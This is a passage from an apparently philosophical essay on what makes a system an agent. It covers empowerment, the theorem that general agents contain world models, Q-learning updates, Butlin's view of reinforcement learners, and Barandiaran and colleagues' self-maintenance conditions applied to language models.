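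*E* = max<sub>*p*(*a*)</sub> *I*(*A*; *S*′)

Here *A* is the action or sequence of actions, and *S*′ is the later reading. *I*(*A*; *S*′) is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all distributions *p*(*a*) the agent could use to choose its actions.

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about (Salge, Glackin and Polani 2013). Suppose a robot on an open floor can step north, south, east or west and can sense which square it is on. It can produce four readings, so its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits. In a corner with walls to the north and east, two of its actions leave it where it was, so it can produce only three readings and its empowerment is about 1.58 bits. If its position sensor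 breaks and always gives the same reading, its empowerment is zero, even though it can still move.

Empowerment doesn't include influence that never reaches the agent's sensors. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive the result, even indirectly, you will never know you have this control. Similarly, the hospital's scan-labelling program changes the treatment of thousands of patients, but its labels don't affect which scan comes next, so its empowerment is zero.

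Measuring the channel correctly requires interventions. Someone who only watched a thermostat would often see the heater on when the room was cold, and might conclude that heaters cool rooms. Switching the heater on and off at random would show that it warms the room.

The mouse example shows that empowerment contains no evaluation. It measures how much the mouse's choices affect its sensor readings, but not how good those readings are. If the mouse can sense its position, its empowerment is about 0.19 bits, which is low because it slips so often. Moving the cheese to the left doesn't change this number, because the formula doesn't depend on where the cheese is. The number also stays the same if the ice sends the mouse the wrong way three times out of four, because a signal that is usually reversed carries as much information as one that is usually correct. Each of these changes ought to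 make the mouse switch sides. Even if the mouse could sense only whether it had got the cheese, its empowerment would be about 0.12 bits in every row of the table.

Empowerment is deliberately defined without regard to whether an ability is useful. Klyubin and colleagues consider an animal that lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. This ability adds to the animal's empowerment even if it has no use. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility rather than of actual reward, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that its own version of the formula contains no goal. The measure also doesn't depend on what the agent actually does, so a robot that never leaves its square on the open floor still has 2 bits of empowerment.

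A system begins to evaluate outcomes when it uses its empowerment value to decide what to do. Klyubin and colleagues also proposed this use, because a system with no particular task may do well to keep its options open. Salge and colleagues compare this to preferring to own a corkscrew even when there is no wine to open. A robot that left the corner because it had fewer options there would be ranking outcomes, but only because someone had given it the rule "more options are better". The rule can also conflict with other goals. If the robot's charger were in the corner, a robot that followed only this rule might never go there.

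Even a lamp with a light sensor beside it has 1 bit of empowerment, though nothing may ever use the sensor's readings. Empowerment is more plausible as a requirement for responsiveness, since a system that can never detect its effects can't adapt by itself when they change. But the system doesn't have to be able to detect them at every moment. When experimenters hid IW's hand, his movements made no difference to what he could see or feel, but he had learned to make them by watching earlier ones.

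### What a versatile agent must contain

An agent can detect its effects without having a model that predicts them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that because the world is its own best model, a machine could behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, without building an internal representation. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment.

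The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent always knows which one it is in. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it has at least two actions, and that each action's probability of leading from one state to another never changes.

The agent is a deterministic rule that selects an action based on a goal and the history so far. A goal may be a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, *n*, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance, where *δ* is the permitted failure rate. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

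Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action leads from one particular state to another. Then someone who can only give the agent goals and see which actions it selects can calculate an estimate, *P̂*, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

Suppose the true probability is 0.75 and the failure rate is 0.1. The estimate is within about 0.065 of the true probability if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and within about 0.0065 if it can handle goals of depth 10,001. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must contain an accurate model if it meets the condition for long enough goals.

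The proof works by getting the agent to place bets. Suppose the mouse can return to the middle square as often as it likes and understands instructions. A tester who can't see the ice tells it to choose right 100 times and either land on the right at most *r* times or land there more than *r* times. The mouse has to commit to one of these with its first move. If *r* is 20, it should bet on "more than 20", because it can expect to land on the right about 75 times. If *r* is 90, it should bet on "at most 90". As the tester raises *r*, the mouse will switch bets at about 75, from which the tester can infer that the chance of moving as chosen is about 0.75. Repeating this for every state and action yields the whole model. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

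Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model on average, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. For agents that choose partly at random, the result requires a failure rate below one half, and the recovered model is less accurate. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) covers partly hidden environments that a tester can reset and probe repeatedly.

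An agent with only immediate goals does not need to know how likely its actions are to succeed. If a mouse only ever has to reach a square with its next move, it needs to know which action is more likely to get it there, but it will choose correctly whether that action works 60% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even a rough estimate of these probabilities from such an agent's policy.

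### An accurate model can go out of date

Although the theorem is about "agents", it assumes competence, and so connects an outcome model with capability. A system that succeeds at enough long tasks must contain information about what its actions do, whether or not it is an agent in any richer sense. Finding a world model inside a very capable system is therefore no further evidence of agency, because its capability already implied the model. The theorem also does not show that every agent has a world model. Frankfurt's spider, for example, may be able to do too little for the theorem to apply.

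The system doesn't need a standard of its own either, because the tester supplies every goal. Richens and colleagues caution that they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows what it contains.

A system can have an excellent outcome model and still fail the test of Kenton and colleagues, which requires it to adapt if its actions come to have different effects. Suppose developers train a policy until it meets the theorem's conditions and then freeze it. If the ice changes so that most moves go the wrong way, the policy still encodes an accurate model of the old ice and may keep acting on that model.

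Richens and colleagues discuss Richens and Everitt's earlier proof that a system able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Together, the theorems imply that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose that whenever a robot presses a button, a lamp lights and a bell rings at the same moment. The robot can pursue any goal involving lamps and bells without knowing whether the light triggers the bell. But if someone unscrews the bulb, the robot needs that knowledge to predict whether the button will still ring the bell.

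### Is a world model a model of oneself as a cause?

A world model of this kind represents what tends to follow each action in each state, so it includes the system's own effects. A system could separate the heater's contribution from that of the afternoon sun by comparing what happens when the heater is on with what happens when it is off.

But the model doesn't represent who performs the action. "Pushing the box moves it" is true whoever pushes. Suppose two identical robots with the same world model share a warehouse, and one of them finds that a box has moved. That robot needs a record of its own commands, as well as the model, to work out whether it moved the box. According to the comparator model of the sense of agency, the human brain keeps a copy of its commands for a similar purpose.

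The agent in the theorem never faces this problem because no other agents share its environment and the history it receives lists every action it has taken. The theorem shows that the agent must learn what its actions do, but assumes that it is told which actions were its own.

### Modelling outcomes as the essence of agency

In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) defines agents by an essential property, the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions. An agent can represent what would happen if it did various things, including things it never does. Davoody Beni calls this property "super-explanatory", which means roughly that it explains why agents share their other typical features. The definition covers both living and artificial agents.

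The chess program fits this account well. It avoids traps and gives up pieces for a later advantage because it examines positions that it will never reach. Bacteria fit less easily. A bacterium turns more often when food becomes scarcer, apparently without representing what would have happened if it had swum straight on. One could reply that its chemistry amounts to a model. Richens and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who holds that an agent is a model of its world rather than having one. But if a model can be that implicit, a thermostat may have one too.

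The predictor proposed by Bengio and colleagues raises another difficulty. It is supposed to take into account how its own forecasts will affect people, without preferring any of the results. If issuing a forecast is an action, the predictor has the essential property of an agent, although its designers didn't intend it to be an agent. If issuing a forecast isn't an action, we need a criterion for actions that the definition doesn't provide. An outcome model represents what each option would lead to, but something else has to determine which outcome to pursue.

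### Assigning self-monitoring to intelligence

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, February 2026) requires much less. It describes agency as the capacity to act on predictions and gives three measurable conditions for it. In these conditions, *S* is the information a system uses to act, *A* is its action, *S*′ is the state that follows, and *H* is uncertainty, measured in bits.

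- **Choice:** *S* does not completely determine the action, so *H*(*A* | *S*) > 0.
- **Effect:** the action makes a difference to what follows, beyond what *S* already predicts, so *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *S*) > 0.
- **Asymmetry:** predicting *S*′ from *S* and *A* leaves more or less uncertainty than working back from *S*′ to *S* and *A*.

To be intelligent, a system must also learn from its interactions, monitor how well its observations, actions and outcomes predict one another, and change what it can sense or do when they no longer predict one another well. Hafez and colleagues conclude that current AI systems have agency but not intelligence, because they learn but don't monitor themselves or adapt in these ways.

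The measures were tested on a simulated running robot controlled by frozen policies. The robot was then disturbed, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to its sensors. A separate monitor, which tracked how well states and actions predicted what came next, detected about 89% of the disturbances, while watching for changes in the robot's reward detected 44%. The comparison favours the monitor somewhat, since it combined four signals and any one of them could trigger a detection. Still, a policy can evidently keep earning reward for a while after its actions stop having their usual effects.

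Hafez and colleagues count these frozen policies as agents, whereas Kenton and colleagues generally would not. They differ because the three conditions don't require a system to respond to its effects, or even to predict them. For example, a coin toss might control a heater, turning it on for heads and off for tails. The room becomes warm when the heater is on and cool when it is off, whatever the temperature was before.

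The coin toss provides 1 bit of choice. The action completely determines the next temperature, which gives 1 bit of effect. But nobody can work back from the next temperature to the earlier one, so there is also an asymmetry. The coin-tossing heater therefore meets all three conditions without predicting anything. An ordinary thermostat fails them because the temperature determines what it does. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position also fails. The conditions measure unpredictability, but the chess program looked like an agent because its moves depended on the results of its search.

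Hafez and colleagues may still be right not to require self-monitoring. A spider can correct its steps without assessing how well its movements generally predict their results. But this doesn't justify dropping the requirement to monitor outcomes. A coding agent that reads a failed test and tries again is registering an effect of its last edit, even if it keeps no statistics on how well its edits predict their results.

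### Does the verdict depend on the description?

These accounts conflict on whether simple systems are agents. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this can be judged only relative to a chosen frame of reference. They start from four conditions: an agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to pursue that goal. In their view, whether a system meets each condition depends on a further choice.

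The boundary between a system and its surroundings can often be moved. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the causal model includes.

Goals are even easier to find, because every system behaves as if it had some goal. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. We need some principle to exclude goals like these. Whether a system is adaptive also depends on what counts as a change. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if only a change in the policy itself counts.

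Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system. They propose that a system can be an agent only if its earlier outputs change how it transforms its inputs, which rules out thermostats. They think researchers can measure this condition objectively.

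But their condition requires similar choices because, as with the heating controller, whether a rule has changed depends on what we include in the system's state. Kagan and colleagues place classical on/off thermostats in the lowest of their three classes and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in the middle one. The reason may be that some thermostats need to remember whether they are already on. If so, the classification depends on whether we notice that memory.

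A verdict on agency can depend on which system and variables we choose without being arbitrary. Similarly, a passenger's speed differs relative to the train and to the platform, but both speeds can be measured. Once we have chosen the system and variables, experiments can often show whether the system's behavior responds to its effects. A rolling rock would keep rolling whatever its rolling brought about, and a broken thermostat would keep selecting 20 degrees even if that setting froze the pipes. Neither result gives us any reason to attribute a goal.

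Abel and colleagues show that several frames are usually possible. They also make the stronger claim that the choice between them is arbitrary, and they leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. Some frames are worse than others. MacDermott and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he will not count as an agent in a model that includes only his decision about the sprinkler and the state of the grass, although he can still walk around his garden. It would be better to say that this model leaves out his agency than that he has stopped being an agent from a certain point of view.

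Whether the hospital's scan-labelling program aims at the right label, a healthy patient, or nothing can depend on how much we include in the system. By the test of Kenton and colleagues, the finished program alone aims at nothing, because it would give the same labels whatever they led to. If the hospital retrains it every month and scores it by how often it agrees with doctors, the program and its training together aim at agreement with doctors, since a different scoring rule would produce different labels. If we also include managers who would intervene when patients came to harm, the larger system aims partly at healthy patients. These answers are compatible because they describe different systems, but only the system that includes the managers would change the labels because patients were dying.

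## Evaluating outcomes: learned reward and the system's own standards

Unlike the scan-labelling program, the hospital's managers treat a patient's death as a bad result and change what happens next because of it. Evaluating an outcome requires both the judgement and the change, so listing deaths in a register isn't enough.

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) separate two questions about evaluation that are easy to confuse: whether a system assesses its own conduct, and whether the standard it uses comes from the system itself. A man who weighs himself every morning to see how close he is to the target his doctor set is assessing his own progress, but by someone else's standard.

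Rafiee and Sutton find large differences in how well kinds of AI program can evaluate their own results. An image classifier can't check a label unless someone supplies the correct one. A program that plans its way to a goal can check whether it has reached it, but the result is usually only a yes or a no. A controller that steers towards a target can measure how far off it is at each moment. Reinforcement learning goes further, because it rates behaviour by its effects over time, including delayed ones. In every case, people choose the standard used to judge the results.

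### One value update

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and a description of the new state. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Nobody tells it which action would have been right, and the best action may bring no immediate reward.

Suppose a program is playing a simple game and stands at a closed door. Behind the door is a room full of coins. Picking up coins earns points, but opening the door earns none. For each state *s* and action *a*, the program stores an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to come, with later rewards counting for less. A common method, Q-learning, corrects the estimate after every move:

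error = *R* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × error

Here *R* is the reward just received. *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the program's estimate of the reward it will collect from now on if it makes its most promising move next. The discount factor *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards, and the learning rate *α* sets how far the estimate moves.

Say the program has so far valued opening the door at 0.5. It opens the door, earns nothing, and arrives in the room, where it values the best action at 0.8. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1:

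error = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22

new value = 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522

The program now rates opening the door slightly higher, although doing so earned no points, because the door led to a room it already rated highly. If the room's value stays at 0.8, the estimate for opening the door reaches about 0.64 after ten such updates and levels off at 0.72, where the error is zero. The corridor leading to the door then gains value in the same way, so credit for the coins passes back along the route to them.

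### Who does the evaluating?

The designer set the standard in the sense that she decided coins earn points. If she had made them lose points, the program would have learned by the same method to leave the door shut. But she did not decide that opening this door is worth 0.522, and she may not know that the game has a door. The program learned that value from what happened after its own moves. An examiner who applies someone else's marking scheme is in a similar position, and we don't usually deny that the examiner is evaluating.

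The program's arithmetic counts as evaluation because the result determines what the program does next. The same distinction applies to the cleaning robot whose designer scores it by the dirt it picks up. If she reads the score at the end of the shift and the robot never receives it, only she evaluates the cleaning. If the robot receives the score as a reward and changes its route to earn more, it evaluates the cleaning too, even if the score is a poor measure of how clean the floors are.

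### Butlin's case for reinforcement learners

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this kind of learning separates machines that are agents from those that are not. The argument builds on the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that action is behaviour governed by thought. Dretske sets three conditions. An internal state of the system must correlate with a feature of its surroundings. The system must learn to behave in a certain way when in that state. And it must learn this partly because of that correlation.

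A bird that tries red pellets and finds them tasty learns to peck at them selectively. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and learning connects that state to pecking. For Dretske, the state now amounts to the thought that there are red pellets ahead, and it causes the pecking because of what it indicates. Dretske requires the connection to be learned, which excludes thermostats, because the manufacturer connected cold to heating. It also excludes the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Daniel Dennett asked why learning should matter so much if evolution or design can set up the same connection. Butlin accepts the learning requirement for the sake of argument and objects to Dretske's account on other grounds.

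AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, poses a problem for Dretske's three conditions. During training on labelled pictures, it develops patterns of activity that correlate with pandas, and the training preserves the connections that lead from those patterns to the label "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its function of classifying pictures isn't enough to make it an agent, since a heart also has a function and isn't an agent.

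Butlin thinks that AlexNet lacks sensitivity to instrumental value. It was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback is the correct label and the next picture doesn't depend on the last answer. A reinforcement learner's next situation does depend on what it has just done, and it usually has to use that dependence to do well. On Butlin's account, an agent selects its outputs through a process that includes learning. That process must draw on information about how outputs affect later inputs and work to increase some kind of feedback over a whole stretch of interaction.

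An agent that learns from reward need not represent where its actions lead. In Monte Carlo control, for example, a program plays a game many times and averages the total reward that followed each action in each state. It then favours the actions with the higher averages. The effects of its moves shape its behaviour even though it keeps no record of which state each move produced.

Butlin's account is less convincing about slot machines. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a program chooses repeatedly between machines and has to find out which pays best. It registers each payout, ranks the machines and changes its choices. Butlin says that such programs are not generally agents, because pulling one lever doesn't change the situation they face next. But a gambler who moves to the better machine is surely doing something, and the results of her earlier pulls guide her. Butlin's condition therefore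 requires an agent to act now in order to be better placed later, as well as to evaluate outcomes.

Under this account, a program that plans with a model its programmer supplied also isn't an agent, because it hasn't learned anything. If programmers wrote a chess program's rules and its method of scoring positions, the program isn't an agent. It would be one if it had learned its scoring by playing thousands of games, even though both versions could search the same positions and play the same move.

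### When the learning stops

Kenton and colleagues generally deny that a frozen policy is an agent, because it would not adapt if its actions came to have different effects. Butlin disagrees, arguing that whether an output is an action depends on what caused it, and that a frozen policy's outputs still result from the right kind of learning. On this view, a program gradually becomes an agent as it trains and remains one after training ends.

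This makes agency depend on a system's history. Suppose developers record what a frozen game-playing policy does in every state, then use supervised learning to train a second network to make the same moves. Butlin holds that the original acts but the copy does not, because the copy's training did not depend on where the moves led. Butlin likewise accepts that "swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult assembled by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first.

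That is hard to accept if swampman sees a cup, reaches for it and corrects his grip when it slips. He passes Frankfurt's test of guidance, which concerns only the movement as it happens.

Butlin's explanation of how a machine can have a standard at all relies more on history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped their owners to reproduce. Something doesn't have a function just because its effects help it persist. If a gas hose leaks and the fumes overcome everyone who comes to mend it, the leak will last, but poisoning people isn't its function. Butlin argues that learning from feedback is enough like natural selection to create real standards, since both can build complex adaptations that reliably bring about results. Reinforcement learning gives the whole system a goal, by which its moves can succeed or fail. On this view, a system that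 isn't alive can have a goal if it has the right history.

We can learn more about whether a frozen policy evaluates outcomes from what it still does than from how it was trained. If it stores estimates of how well each action will turn out, such as 0.522, and takes the action with the highest one, it still evaluates predicted outcomes. It no longer checks those predictions against actual outcomes, so they may be out of date. A network that has only learned to copy moves may not rank its options this way, and researchers would have to look inside it to find out.

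### Searching ahead and acting for reasons

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of what we may reasonably call acting for reasons. The earlier paper describes one such system, R-Max, which keeps one table of the state it expects after each action and another of the reward it expects in each state. Before every move, it works through the possible sequences of actions up to a fixed length, adds up the expected rewards for each, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total.

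In the game with the door, searching ahead lets a program adjust sooner when the game changes. Suppose the first program's estimate for opening the door has settled at 0.72, and walking away is worth 0. The game then changes so that opening the door loses a point and ends the game. After one loss, the estimate falls only to 0.548. If the program always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will open the door and lose six times before it walks away. A program that searches ahead would switch to walking away as soon as the new result was in its table. If someone corrected the table before the game began, this program would never open the door.

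This resembles the standard theory of action. One table plays roughly the role of the belief that a switch will light the room, the other that of the desire for light, and the search combines them. Realists about the mind can still deny that rows in a table are beliefs. But the resemblance would remain even if the program stopped learning. As long as it still searched, it would choose each move based on the move's predicted results, so those predictions would explain the move at the time and not only through the program's training history.

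### A language model trained in both ways

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in existing text. Butlin treats this as very similar to supervised learning, because the feedback is the word that came next, and the model's guess has no effect on the rest of the text. When people later use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input. But the model hasn't had a chance to learn to exploit this, so Butlin concludes that a model trained only to predict existing text is not an agent. Some translation programs compare several whole sentences before choosing one. Butlin does not think this makes them agents either, because they don't choose a sentence for its effect on later inputs.

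Many models are then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on people's judgements of their replies. Whether this meets Butlin's condition depends on what we count as one output. If an output is a whole reply, the model answers, receives a rating and moves on to an unrelated question, much like the program at the slot machines. The condition seems to be met if an output is a single word, because each word then changes the input for the next and the reward depends on the finished sequence.

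A coding agent is a clearer case if its developers rewarded it for finishing long tasks. Finding the right file at step three brings no reward until the tests pass at step thirty, so training has to give the search for the file some of the credit for passing. The agent may then look for files for the same kind of reason that the game program opens doors. Its developers still decided that passing the tests counted as success.

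### Three conditions for an agent

Some philosophers think that last fact is enough to show that the machine is not an agent. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts from a description that fits most definitions in use: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. The paper draws three conditions for agency from this description.

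The first is individuality, meaning the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A living cell does this by producing its own parts and the membrane around them, so it would be a unit even if nobody were there to describe it. A gas, by contrast, takes its limits from its container, and a desk, a lamp, a pen and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.

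Interactional asymmetry means that the system must be the source of its activity. Barandiaran and colleagues test for this by looking for modulation, which means that an agent can sometimes change the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. A person diving off a cliff does this by jumping, although gravity causes the rest of the motion. They don't test whether the system spends its own energy, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. They also don't use a statistical measure of influence, because a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move through the air in nearly the same way.

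Normativity means that a system's activity can succeed or fail by a norm that the system itself generates. A planet's motion doesn't meet this condition, because a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they don't serve any norm of hers, so they are not actions.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

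| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the activity? | Does the activity serve its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism steers it towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

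Their definition describes a kind of organisation that would meet all three conditions. It defines an agent as a self-sustaining network that regulates its interactions with its environment by "the norms established by its own viability conditions". Each process in the network depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. Because the network has to keep working in order to exist, some things are good or bad for it whatever anyone thinks, as food and poison are for a bacterium.

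### Registering one's own decline

A candle flame also sustains itself, by melting the wax it burns, but it does nothing to protect itself from a draught. Self-maintenance alone is all or nothing, since the flame either lasts or goes out and cannot do better or worse while it burns.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, who co-wrote the 2009 definition, had added the missing ability in 2005 and called it adaptivity. An adaptive system detects that it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive and corrects the drift before it reaches them. In a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, Di Paolo divides this process into phases in which the system senses a negative tendency, activates a response, overturns the tendency and switches the response off.

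When a bacterium swims into water with less sugar and changes direction until the sugar increases, it monitors an outcome and corrects it. On Di Paolo's view, it also evaluates the outcome, because its survival determines which changes are for the worse. This kind of evaluation is much simpler than forming an opinion and requires no beliefs.

The bacterium in the table has a metabolism that controls its steering. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open what to say about useful behaviour, such as a reflex, that comes from a mechanism working independently of the rest of the organism. A bacterium whose receptors drew it towards a certain chemical, whether or not it could digest that chemical, would be following a fixed rule that usually helped, as a robot follows its programmer's rule.

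### Why a robot's standards are said to be on loan

The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote in 1968 that an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". Artefacts get their identity from people, who treat them as units. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, we usually call a robot an agent only because its parts form a single moving body and it performs well by criteria that an observer or designer finds useful. We could count a cleaning robot's charging dock as part of the robot or as part of the room, and nothing the robot does would show either choice to be wrong.

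They support this with a regress argument. If a robot is a unit only because an observer treats it as one, the observer must already be a unit. If the observer is a unit only because another observer treats it as one, the explanation never ends. So some things must be units in their own right, and organisms are the obvious candidates.

Barandiaran and colleagues take a similar view of norms. They argue that an observer's judgement that a system is doing well doesn't give the system a norm of its own, so researchers should not treat a system that merely optimises an externally fixed function as a model of agency. This excludes the game program, because its designer fixed the points.

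This condition is easy to weaken without noticing. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which proposes a typology of AI agents, cites the three conditions but takes normativity to mean that specific goals or objectives guide the system's behaviour, a standard any reinforcement learner would meet. *A Matter of Time* (2026) objects to similarly lenient theories because the concept of agency stops distinguishing anything if we ascribe it wherever an observer can identify a preferred state. The paper calls for a theory that keeps agency tied to material self-production.

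### Language models and the demand for their own norms

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. They find it hard even to say what the individual would be. It might be the text the system is processing, the network that transforms that text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes, but none of these produces or sustains itself.

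Barandiaran and Almendros also argue that the models lack norms of their own, because engineers chose the error function that shaped them and nothing the models write puts their existence at risk. Their text has the structure of purposeful human writing because they learned from such writing. Barandiaran and Almendros are less negative about interactional asymmetry. A bare model only responds to prompts, and they compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes to tell him what he is doing. But a model's output feeds back into its input, and with tools, stored notes and plans it can determine more of what it does.

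Barandiaran and Almendros argue that the models have no norms, partly because a model never "realizes" its mistake unless someone prompts it to look. This evidence is weak, since they also report that developers now often build self-checking into models that reason step by step, and a coding agent can discover a failed test without a person pointing it out. Their other reason, that the model has nothing at stake, does not depend on how well the model checks its work. They acknowledge that philosophers who think of the mind as information processing could comfortably call these systems agents.

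In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) likewise contrast current AI with a bacterium. They argue that AI systems only seem goal-directed, because they work within objectives people specified beforehand. But they leave open that future artificial systems could have basic agency, even without consciousness.

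Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, try to explain what a system must do to generate its own standard. It must compress its microscopic details into a few variables of its own, which in turn constrain those details, and it must regulate the gap between the state it anticipates and the state it reaches. They accept that language models and other deep-learning systems have internal variables that shape what they do, but object that engineers fitted those variables to an outside objective, whereas a bacterium organises itself around keeping its metabolism going.

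One of their examples doesn't quite show this. The bacterium *E. coli* shuts down genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because warmth usually comes before a shortage of oxygen. When experimenters reversed the usual pattern, the bacteria evolved a weaker link between warmth and the shutdown. The lineage adapted, but no individual bacterium needed to, much as a frozen policy changes only when its developers retrain it.

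*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) gives a different reason for denying that current language models are agents. Sarma holds that an agent must treat some boundaries as non-negotiable and stop when it is about to cross one. A pilot whose instruments contradict each other stops because it would be wrong to continue, not because stopping scores better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score, so a gain in one can always make up for a loss in another.

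This is a fair description of the training, but Sarma's conclusion about how the trained model works doesn't follow from it. Natural selection also favours traits by a single measure, reproductive success, and it produced people who refuse to trade some things for anything. A language model doesn't need to calculate its reward when it answers a question. It might have learned to stop in certain situations regardless of the reward, and only tests of the model could show whether it had.

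### Did evolution lend us our standards?

People do not choose their most basic standards. Natural selection gave them a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar. The argument that a machine's standards are borrowed because they originated outside it therefore proves too much, since it would make human standards borrowed too.

Defenders of the three conditions can reply that a system's norms may come from outside it. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that social norms come partly from other people. Such a norm still belongs to the individual who adopts it, acts on it, and is better or worse off depending on whether they succeed. Similarly, evolution may explain why a bacterium needs sugar, but the bacterium itself must get sugar to survive, whereas a game-playing program remains intact even if it loses every game.

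This reply is better than an appeal to origins, but a program that is still learning meets much of what it requires. Success and failure affect the program, because they change the estimates that determine its next move. To exclude such a program, defenders of the reply have to insist that failure must threaten the system's existence or identity, not just change its behaviour.

### Does pursuing a goal require self-maintenance?

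It isn't obvious why a threat to existence should matter so much. The chess program gains nothing by winning, but its search for checkmate is no less directed. Some actions also destroy the agent, as when a soldier throws herself on a grenade to save the people around her. According to the full 2009 definition, the way an agent regulates an interaction must help to maintain some of the processes that constitute the agent. The soldier's act ends all of those processes, yet it is clearly an action.

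The best reply is that what an agent maintains need not be its body. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that asserts its identity through the person's actions. They work hard to write well, for example, partly because they identify as philosophers. Perhaps the soldier, in her last second, remains true to the person she has been. But this stretches the idea of self-maintenance a long way. It also means that metabolism no longer separates agents from other systems, which Barandiaran and colleagues accept, since they consider life sufficient for agency but not necessary.

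Their examples don't establish the full condition either. We can say that tremors aren't actions because no goal guides them, without requiring that an action's goal be self-generated. The regress argument shows that some things must be individuals without an observer's help, but not that every agent must be.

The word "loaned" also obscures a difference between the workplace and the game program. The workplace would no longer exist if everyone forgot about grouping the desk with the lamp. The program's estimates, however, are stored in its memory and guide its behavior whether or not anyone is watching. If a distant space probe went on learning from its on-board reward after everyone who built it had died, its standard would have come from its builders but would no longer depend on them.

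### Could engineers build a machine that maintains itself?

Even if self-maintenance is necessary, machines might achieve it. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) reports that some theorists who emphasise self-maintenance tie autonomy to metabolism, and so tend to deny that current artificial systems can be autonomous. Others accept synthetic forms of self-maintenance. Engineers can already give a robot internal variables, such as its battery charge, and reward it for keeping them within limits.

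Horibe and Suzuki reply that this only moves the reward inside the machine, because an observer still decides what counts as stable. They suggest building systems that can persist only by maintaining their own organisation. Rafiee and Sutton also think that full autonomy is not yet possible, and ask whether an artificial agent ought to maintain its battery, its hardware or the skills it has learned.

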